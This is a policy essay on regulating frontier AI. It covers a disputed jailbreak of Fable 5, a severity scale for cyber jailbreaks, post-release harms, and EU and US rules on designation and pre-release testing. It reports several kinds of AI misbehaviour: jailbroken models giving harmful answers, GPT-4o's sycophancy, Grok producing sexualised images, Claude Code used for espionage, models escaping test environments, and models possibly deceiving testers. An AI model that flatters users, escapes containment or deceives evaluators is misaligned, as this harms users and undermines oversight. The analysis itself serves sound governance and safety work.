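The first jailbreak claim came from a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. He announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also said that he had talked the model out of its refusals but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious dangers, and that a wider review of recent use had found no case of anyone defeating them.

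On this evidence the claim looks overstated. A screenshot of a model discussing explosives does not show that it gave anyone useful help. But only Anthropic could check which model had produced the answers and what other users were doing, and it had an obvious interest in the result. The two sides also defined a jailbreak differently. Pliny counted answers to questions the model should have refused, whereas Anthropic required meaningful help with a dangerous activity. Lawmakers who wanted developers to report jailbreaks would have to choose between these definitions, and the number of reports would depend heavily on their choice.

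This kind of dispute is likely to recur. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI explained how a model can look very robust in its system card, yet have embarrassing outputs appear on social media within hours. Companies concentrate their defences on a few kinds of misuse, and other requests remain much easier to unblock. A successful jailbreak on a lightly defended topic is therefore little evidence that heavily defended topics are vulnerable, just as a good test result on biological weapons is little evidence that the model is robust elsewhere.

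The second claim was the Amazon report, which led the US government to restrict access to the model. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic confirmed this but disputed that it mattered. It found that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and cheap. Anthropic also said the behaviour fell within a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

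The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and restored access on 1 July. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Despite thousands of hours of testing, a bypass had been found within three days. It was apparently minor, but officials had no agreed way to distinguish a minor bypass from a serious one.

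### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for grading such findings. It developed the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should represent several times the danger of the one below it.

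An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
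| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The total of the four scores determines the level unless the capability gain is zero. In that case, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Assessors may raise a calculated level, for example if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4,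 and a database attack that common tutorials already teach is CJS-0.

The severity rating of the same jailbreak can also change over time as other tools become able to do what the jailbroken model does. Log4Shell, a critical flaw in logging software that a large share of the world's servers used, became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would get a serious rating. A jailbreak that let a model find it today would be rated zero, because every vulnerability scanner now detects it.

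This moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to a particular jailbreak, but it works less well as a measure of overall danger. Suppose five companies release models that can all find a certain kind of flaw. A jailbreak of any one of them then scores zero, because an attacker could use one of the other four. Yet attackers are better off than they were before any of the five came out. A regulator using the scale should at least record the date of each score, and should include in the baseline only tools that an attacker can use without a second jailbreak. Anthropic's comparison for the Amazon report seems to meet the second condition, since Anthropic says the other models found the flaws without any bypass.

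Anthropic grades its own failures. By its account, the Amazon report revealed nothing that weaker models couldn't do, so the report would presumably have scored zero on a scale that Anthropic published within days of regaining permission to sell the model. The rule against lowering a score gives little protection, because whoever chooses the existing tools for the comparison largely determines the capability gain, and a gain of zero ends the assessment. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", which leaves open whether there were any at the level below.

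The scale has some safeguards against this. Outsiders who know the method can check the capability gain by giving older models the same task. Amazon helped draft the scale and had reported the bypass, but it is a major investor in Anthropic and so not neutral. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

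The objection is right about who should do the scoring, but it does not discredit the axes. CNAS independently proposed a similar set a few days earlier for government assessors, who would reproduce the attack and try it on other companies' models. Three of its axes (universality, unlocks and diffusion) roughly match breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or extended autonomous work. The CJS scale has no direct equivalent, which is a weakness because the most worrying attacks take many steps. The criteria are probably reasonable, since a company whose product is at stake and a think tank with no product to sell arrived at such similar ones.

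### Harmful uses that tests missed

Some of the worst problems discovered after release involved little or no clever prompting. In the three best-known cases from 2025 and early 2026, discovery took from about two days to several months.

| Case | Release | Discovery | Correction | Who found it | Would a feasible test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic update to GPT-4o | 25 April 2025 | By 27 April | Partial fix on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | Users | Yes |
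| Sexualised images made with Grok | Late December 2025 | Within days | Restrictions on 9 and 14 January 2026 | Users, victims and journalists | Yes, easily |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Preview in February 2025, general release on 22 May | Mid-September 2025 | Account bans over about ten days | Anthropic | Partly |

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Users posted examples almost immediately. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days after the release and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI said on 2 May that its standard tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off,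 but OpenAI launched the update anyway. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

Such a test was feasible. Researchers at Anthropic had published ways of measuring sycophancy in 2023, and OpenAI's own guidelines included an instruction that its models not flatter people. OpenAI had also received a warning about the problem, but it gave more weight to measures of whether people liked the model, which are a very poor way to detect flattery. Bereaved families have since sued OpenAI over conversations with the same model.

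OpenAI now has a better method for catching such problems. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and counted how often the result broke its content rules. It forecast, for example, that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When OpenAI checked the method on the previous model, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. With a label for flattery, the same method would very likely have caught the problem in the April 2025 update. But the method relies on past conversations, so it cannot reveal a use that only becomes possible with a new feature. OpenAI also left out conversations with images.

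In late December 2025 the social network X introduced a feature that made it easy for users to alter other people's photographs with Grok, a model from its sister company xAI. Within days, many users were asking Grok to undress women and, in some cases, children, and Grok was publishing the results in its replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reporters still obtained such images some weeks later.

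xAI had good reason to expect this use. Apps that remove clothes from photographs had existed since at least 2019, and in May 2025 the news site 404 Media had reported that Grok would edit photographs to show women in underwear on request. A tester could have checked for this with a few photographs in perhaps an afternoon. It is unclear whether xAI ran such a test, but if it did, it either ignored or accepted the result. Outsiders found the problem about as quickly as they had found GPT-4o's flattery, yet xAI took around two weeks to introduce its first restriction, compared with two days at OpenAI. Faster detection would have helped little, because xAI was slow to act on what it already knew.

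The espionage campaign took much longer to discover because its victims could not see that an AI model was involved. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts and worked out the scale of the operation. In November it published a report attributing the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had attacked about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Some security researchers complained that the report contained too little technical detail for anyone else to verify it. If the group had used an open-weight model, the campaign might never have been discovered.

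The campaign only partly supports the view of Goemans and colleagues that developers cannot foresee every use of their models. Governments and companies had worried about AI-assisted hacking for years, and in August 2025 Anthropic had reported that a criminal used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations. Before release, testers could have run a long exercise against a simulated network, disguising their requests as legitimate security work. This would probably have shown much of what the tool could do for an attacker.

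No test could have shown who was making the requests. The group presented its operation as authorised security testing, and real security testers make the same requests every day. In its later rules for Fable 5, Anthropic accepts that context separates legitimate penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) from a crime. It decided to block such work for everyone until it has a better way of recognising trusted users, so both spies and honest security professionals lose access.

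## Deciding which models carry obligations before release

No law can require weeks of adversarial testing for every released model, so lawmakers have to select some models or developers for special obligations. Designation is the rule or decision that makes this selection. A designation procedure has to settle what to measure, who decides, when they decide, and whether they can revise the decision later. Revision is especially important for capabilities discovered only after release.

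### What a rule can measure

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Developers have to plan it in advance, so they know before training ends whether a rule based on it will apply to them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that compute also combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure that is fairly easy to estimate. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Its worse defect for late discoveries is that it stays the same even though a better scaffold or a bigger token budget can make a released model more capable.

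Tested capability is much closer to what rule-makers care about, but AISI's hacking tests showed that the same model could score above or below a threshold depending on how many tokens the testers allow. A capability threshold therefore has to specify the tools and token budget as well as the score.

Lawmakers use developer size, usually measured by annual revenue, to spare start-ups and universities from duties they cannot afford. This criterion does not measure the model itself. It works as long as only rich companies can build dangerous models, but less well when a small company can improve somebody else's open-weight model.

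A model's reach is the number of people or businesses that use it. Nobody can measure reach before release, so it cannot determine who must test beforehand, but wide reach is a good reason to examine a model again afterward. The flattery in GPT-4o mattered largely because so many people used ChatGPT. But a model that helps someone make a pathogen can be dangerous with only one user.

### The EU's compute presumption

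The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Each provider, meaning the company that markets the model under its own name, has basic duties, mainly about documentation and copyright. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Heavier duties, including testing and incident reporting, apply to models "with systemic risk".

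Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ operations. The procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52* and the guidelines then runs as follows:

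1. The provider estimates the compute before the main training run starts. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.
2. If the total has passed 10²⁵, or the provider learns that it will, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may therefore have to do so before training is complete.
3. The provider may attach arguments that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. It can use benchmark results or forecasts of them, and bears the burden of proof.
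4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. The heavier duties apply while it decides.

A provider cannot avoid its obligations by pointing to its safeguards. The European Commission takes the view that a capable model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep managing. This seems right given how often testers have got past safeguards. Even after a successful rebuttal, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse that decision. For example, a developer that won its exemption by showing weak hacking results would probably have to notify the Commission again if a new scaffold made those results obsolete.

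The count of operations includes the compute that a provider uses to generate private training data, even data it later discards. But it excludes the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model improves by learning from a larger one. A company could use 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a large model, distil a small one from it, and count only the small one's own training and the data generated for it. The Commission might still treat the two as a single model, since it regards a provider's later development work as part of the original model's lifecycle. The guidelines do not settle how to reconcile these positions.

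### Designation after release

The Commission can also designate a model trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. Article 52 sets no time limit, so the Commission can do this long after release.

Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The Commission must consider a model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its dataset, its training compute, its inputs and outputs, its benchmark performance, its autonomy, the tools it has access to and its number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Because the criteria include tools, the Commission can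 take account of at least some improvements that don't change the model's parameters.

A provider designated under these criteria must meet the heavier duties from the moment the Commission informs it. It has not broken the law by releasing the model without the tests those duties would have required. That is fair to a provider that could not have known, but designation comes too late to require those tests before release and can only impose duties for the rest of the model's life. By contrast, if a provider passed the compute threshold and failed to notify the Commission, its duties date back to when the model met the condition, and it may be fined.

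Designated providers must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and another six months after a refusal before requesting one again. They must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

The weak point is that providers don't always have to tell the Commission what they find. According to the guidelines, unless the Commission adopts further benchmarks by delegated act (secondary legislation), a provider has to notify it only because of training compute or because the provider has substantially modified a model that already has high-impact capabilities. So a provider that discovers surprising abilities in a smaller model has no duty under Article 52 to report them, and the Commission has to learn of them from its experts, the press, a whistleblower or a competitor.

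### People who modify a model

The Commission considers someone who modifies a model, such as a customer who fine-tunes it, to be the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the new model is too, and its provider must notify the Commission.

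The fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed usually took less than 1% of the original compute, so a 33% threshold will miss most of the modifications that matter here. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and calls it primarily forward-looking. It justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, but the effects of small modifications can be just as hard to foresee. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still pursue somebody who made a dangerous change below the threshold, although modifiers would have little warning.

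Oddly, the fallback rule can make a modifier a provider only because they do not know how much compute the original model took. If they do not know the figure and cannot estimate it, their threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original was a model with systemic risk. Suppose someone spends 4 × 10²² operations fine-tuning a model that took 4 × 10²⁴. If they know the original figure, they have used 1% of it and are well below the threshold, but if they can neither find nor estimate it, they have exceeded 3.3 × 10²² and become a provider, though only with the basic duties and only for the modification.

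### What changed in Europe in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes. The amendments did not change how the Act classifies general-purpose models. Articles 51 and 52 have no marked changes in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July, and the presumption still starts at 10²⁵ operations.

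On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Three weeks later its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models. These channels may be more useful than the fines for late discoveries, because the people who use them are likely to know things the Commission does not.

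### Coverage under the American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other material modifications. Most of the demanding duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties.

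New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally had different definitions, but amendments brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million threshold. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar and also applies its main duties only to large frontier developers.

A company can easily apply these tests to work out its own status. But California's law has no counterpart to designation by the Commission, so no official can extend the obligations to a single model because it has turned out to be dangerous. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, which the legislature would have to adopt. That process could correct an outdated threshold, but it would be far too slow for a model whose new capability was discovered last month.

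### The executive order of June 2026

The US federal government has chosen a capability test. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. As WSGR Data Advisor points out, this puts the decision with a national security agency rather than a civilian regulator or standards body.

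Covered status has few direct consequences. The order calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps select. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

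The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This is narrower than some summaries suggest, because it does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. The White House announced that they had met the deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use them. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. On 29 September the administration added another executive order and an accord with the industry.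 Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

By 13 October the framework was still not public, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. That goes beyond the text of the order but probably describes the incentives fairly, because a company that has seen the government restrict a competitor's model within days of launch will be reluctant to refuse a voluntary review. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), Skadden advises developers to consider whether their release timetables should allow for the 30 days.

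Secrecy keeps developers from training a model to do well or badly on the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold makes sense or whether the testers used enough tokens to find out what a model could do. The order does not provide for appeals. It requires the agencies to maintain the benchmark, so they can update it, but does not mention retesting a model after release.

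### A model that improves after release

Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations and releases it in the EU and the United States. Three months later somebody publishes a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on a hacking task. On that task, the model now performs like one trained with

5 × 4 × 10²⁴ = 2 × 10²⁵ operations

The model now performs like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU threshold. But the compute counted under the law is still 4 × 10²⁴, because nobody has trained the model further. If the improvement had come from fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute, the total would have risen only to 4.04 × 10²⁴. A model trained with C operations performs like one above a threshold T once its gain exceeds T/C. For this model, T/C is 2.5 for the EU threshold and 25 for California's.

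The starting figure is realistic. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The Commission's rule of thumb for simpler models is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a much better reasoner built on the same base model.

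| Rule | Could it reach the improved model? |
|---|---|
| EU compute presumption | No, the count stays at 4 × 10²⁴ |
| EU designation under Annex XIII | Yes, if the Commission finds out and considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models |
| EU rule on modifiers | Not for a scaffold; for fine-tuning, usually only above about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| California, New York and Illinois | No, the count is a twenty-fifth of the threshold |
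| June 2026 executive order | Perhaps, if the NSA tests the model again and it passes the secret threshold, but the developer's cooperation is voluntary |

The only binding route is therefore designation by the Commission, which is uncertain because the standard is the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A model that performed like GPT-4 on one task in late 2026 would hardly count as one of the most advanced. The Commission might have a stronger case based on the model's impact, particularly if it had many business users. Alternatively, the gain might be much larger than 5.

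Under a relative standard, a dangerous model may drop out of the category just because other models improve. The moving baseline in Anthropic's jailbreak scale has the same problem.

The developer in the example already has some duties. Its model was trained with well over 10²³ operations, so the company must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. That would help the Commission build a case. Providers of free and open-source models below the systemic-risk class are exempt from this duty, even though nobody can recall their models after release. Anyone can download and test these models, though, which makes the exemption less harmful.

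### Which mistakes cost more

A false positive is a harmless model that has to meet the heavier duties, and a false negative is a dangerous one that escapes them. Suppose the duties cost C per model and would prevent harm worth H if the model turned out to be dangerous. If the probability of danger is p, it is worth covering the model when

p × H > C, or p > C/H

If the duties cost €5 million and the harm would cost €2 billion (both figures are invented), it would be worth covering any model with more than a 1 in 400 chance of being dangerous. This is the usual argument for low thresholds, and it is a strong one for severe harms.

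But the duties prevent harm only if they reveal the danger. If testing before release had a one in ten chance of revealing the capability, H would fall to €200 million and the break-even probability would rise to 1 in 40. Lowering the compute threshold is therefore a rather poor way to address capabilities that testers would miss anyway. It would also apply the duties to many more models, and a regulator with a fixed number of staff would have less time for each.

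It is useful to make classification mistakes easy to correct, but the EU's procedure does this better for harmless models above the compute threshold than for dangerous ones below it. The provider of a harmless model has the evidence and every reason to present it, while the people who know most about a dangerous model usually gain nothing by telling the Commission. A duty to notify the Commission of unexpected capabilities, whatever the model's compute, would close much of this gap with little added burden. This may not need a new law, because Article 51 of the AI Act already lets the Commission supplement its benchmarks by delegated act.

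The case for setting a lower threshold before release, and accepting the false positives that result, is strongest for open-weight models. Designating such a model after release comes too late for every copy already downloaded, whereas designation can still do some good when a company can withdraw or restrict its model.

A sensible rule would use compute to select models for a brief initial assessment, then use capability to decide which of them carry the more demanding duties. It would reassess capability when there is new evidence. The EU's rules include most of these elements, though they rely heavily on the Commission to notice the evidence. The state laws use only a compute threshold and a revenue test. The federal order has a capability test but no binding duties.

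### Is release the right moment?

All of this assumes that the danger begins when outsiders get access, but a company's own staff may use a model for months before then. During that time, somebody could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could do damage while working on the company's systems. In several incidents in 2026, models escaped their test environments and reached outside systems, and the European Parliament's Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of one of them from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*).

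European law covers only some internal uses of AI models. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that used its own unreleased model to decide on loans would clearly be covered. A laboratory that used one only for AI research probably would not be, and the case of a laboratory whose unreleased model writes most of the code for its commercial products is unclear. If a model is going to be placed on the market, the duty to notify can arise during training, and the Commission considers the model's lifecycle to begin with the main training run. A model that the company never intends to release can fall entirely outside the rules.

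California's definition works better for models that are never released. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model, whether or not it releases one. Large frontier developers must address the catastrophic risks of internal use in their published safety frameworks and send summaries of their assessments to the state. The federal framework covers models under development, but its access window is tied to a planned release to partners, so the window doesn't obviously apply to a model that stays in-house.

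The main objection to making internal use the trigger is practical. A laboratory may produce hundreds of versions of a model, most of which staff try briefly and discard. If each needed a full assessment before anyone could run it, research would slow down a great deal for little benefit. The developer also could not assess a model without first running it in some form. Internal use exposes far fewer people than a public launch, and the company can still switch the model off.

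These are good reasons not to apply every release duty to every internal version, but weak reasons to have no duties before release. A rule could cover a model once its training passes the threshold, require a basic assessment before staff give it broad access to company systems or let it work unsupervised, and leave the full set of tests until release. The rule would still miss a small model with a surprising capability, but the regulator would at least know which powerful models existed. European regulators currently may not know about a powerful model if the company that built it only uses it internally.

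## Testing before release and allowing for what tests miss

These laws usually require the developer of a covered model to assess its dangers before release, although everyone involved knows that users will later find things the testers missed. A law cannot sensibly require the developer to find every dangerous capability, because nobody could tell on release day whether it had done so. But it can require the developer to search seriously, allow for what the search probably missed, and base its release decision on both.

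### From a threat to a decision

A test that supports a release decision has six steps:

1. **Choose the threat.** The most common ones in companies' safety policies are help with biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).
2. **Fix the attacker's resources and time.** A novice with a laptop and a free weekend needs different help from a state-backed team with a year. This choice determines the tools, the token budget and the number of attempts that testers should allow.
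3. **Elicit.** Testers try to get as much out of the model as that attacker could. They should also test it with its refusals switched off, since the attacker may find a jailbreak.
4. **Compare the result with a threshold.** The developer should have set the threshold before seeing the result.
5. **Add a safety margin.** This is the allowance left between what the tests show and the level of risk that the developer treats as unacceptable.
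6. **Decide.** The developer can release the model, strengthen its safeguards, restrict access or hold it back.

A model meets OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which METR quotes, if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the comparison year is fixed, a model cannot fall below the threshold just because its competitors have improved.

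The margin is the hardest step to get right. Suppose a developer measures hacking ability by the length of task a model can complete, and treats 40 hours as the threshold. Its tests give a result of 8 hours. The developer thinks that better elicitation might triple this, and that new scaffolds might double it again during the model's time on the market. The adjusted figure is

8 × 3 × 2 = 48 hours

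The model would pass easily if there were no margin, but it fails once the margin is applied. To pass with the margin, it would have to score below 40 / (3 × 2), or about 6.7 hours. These numbers are invented, but a factor of 3 for elicitation is not excessive, given that AISI's estimate for the most advanced models rose sevenfold when it raised the token limit.

Multiplying the factors may overstate the risk, because they overlap. If users will spend more tokens than the testers did, the developer could easily count the resulting gain twice. This kind of margin also fails when a model scores zero, since no multiple of zero reaches the threshold. Testers then have to look at the component skills, such as finding a flaw or writing working exploit code, and judge how close the model is to combining them.

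A law that set the same factor for every developer would be simple to enforce, but it would remove an incentive to test thoroughly. A developer that tests with a large budget and good scaffolds has less hidden capability to allow for, so it can defend a smaller margin. Under a fixed factor, it would gain nothing from the extra work and might even do worse, because better elicitation raises the measured score.

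Another objection is that capabilities are growing so fast that every leading model will soon fall inside any reasonable margin. That may well be true for hacking. But when a model fails the test, the developer usually has to strengthen its safeguards, and doing that unnecessarily is a much smaller burden than a ban.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers most of these steps for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but providers that sign can use the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. According to thezvi's *The Week in AI Governance*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the companies that committed to signing, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to demonstrate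 this in another way.

The Code requires testers to elicit a model's capabilities with at least state-of-the-art methods, which may include more computation at the time of use, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning. Testers must at least match what the relevant attackers could realistically do. They must also match how people are expected to use the model, including the kinds of systems that others have already built around similar models. After Poetiq's result in late 2025, for example, a signatory would have had trouble defending a test of puzzle-solving that used no scaffold. The Code also requires signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, though nobody yet has a reliable method for this.

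Signatories have to sort each systemic risk into tiers. METR quotes the relevant measure: the tiers must be measurable, must refer to the model's capabilities, and must include at least one that the model has not reached. In deciding whether a risk is acceptable, signatories then have to include a safety margin that takes account of three sources of error:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment;
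- the tests may have drawn out less than the model can do;
- people may get round the safeguards.

These closely match the ways late discoveries happen, so the drafters clearly had the problem in mind. But the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin and does not specify its size, and the company makes the first judgement of what is appropriate.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. It can also skip it if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified, but then it must allow for the additional uncertainty. The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but signatories could come to rely on it routinely, so the AI Office should probably check how hard each one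 searched.

A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, and if necessary restrict or withhold the model. It must also send the AI Office a report explaining its reasons for proceeding, including the safety margins it used and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

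This last requirement may be the most useful one for late discoveries. Suppose a company justifies a release because its model cannot complete a simulated network attack with 50 million tokens. If a new scaffold lets the model complete the attack with 10 million, the company cannot easily argue that nothing important has changed, because it has already stated the condition its release depended on, and this is true even if the regulator did not foresee the scaffold.

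The main weakness is that companies still define acceptable risk for themselves. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The policies often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. If a company never says what risk it would consider unacceptable, a regulator will have trouble proving that it should not have gone ahead.

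### How companies' own policies allow for later improvements

Much of the law depends on these policies, because both the EU Code and California's SB 53 tell companies to write one. In December 2025 METR counted 12 published policies. Nine included conditions for halting a release, but only seven included an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests. The five without that intention were from Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. A company that promises to stop at a threshold, but not to test thoroughly, can release a model that has crossed the threshold without breaking its promise, because poor tests can miss the capability.

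METR recorded only whether an element was present. Stelling and colleagues judged the same 12 companies much less favorably, scoring them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the industry on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could improve a lot by adopting what others already do.

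Their standard explicitly covers later enhancements. Under it, thresholds should include margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, and companies should update their safeguards when scaffolds improve, even if the model stays the same. The companies scored poorly in both areas that include these practices. The median was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, and 21% for risk treatment, which includes monitoring over time. Even a company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest figure for any area, which suggests that nobody in the industry had a good method yet. Companies would gain less from borrowing competitors' practices here than in governance, where the equivalent figure was 75%.

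Many of the policies also leave the important decisions open. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for actions as serious as pausing development, and several measured risk relative to their competitors. If every company did this, they could all lower their standards together.

The assessment is a year old, and companies may do more than their policies promise, but an outside regulator can enforce only what a company has written down.

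### What American states require developers to publish

California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on publication. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it sets thresholds, assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators.

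| Law | Publication | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report by the time of each release | None required, but the report must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Close to California's requirements | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Also requires a published safety framework | An annual independent audit from 2028 |

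None of the three laws sets a capability threshold or a minimum margin. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The later amendments removed that ban, which would have given the state a direct way to stop a release. However, a developer could not have known in advance what a court would consider unreasonable.

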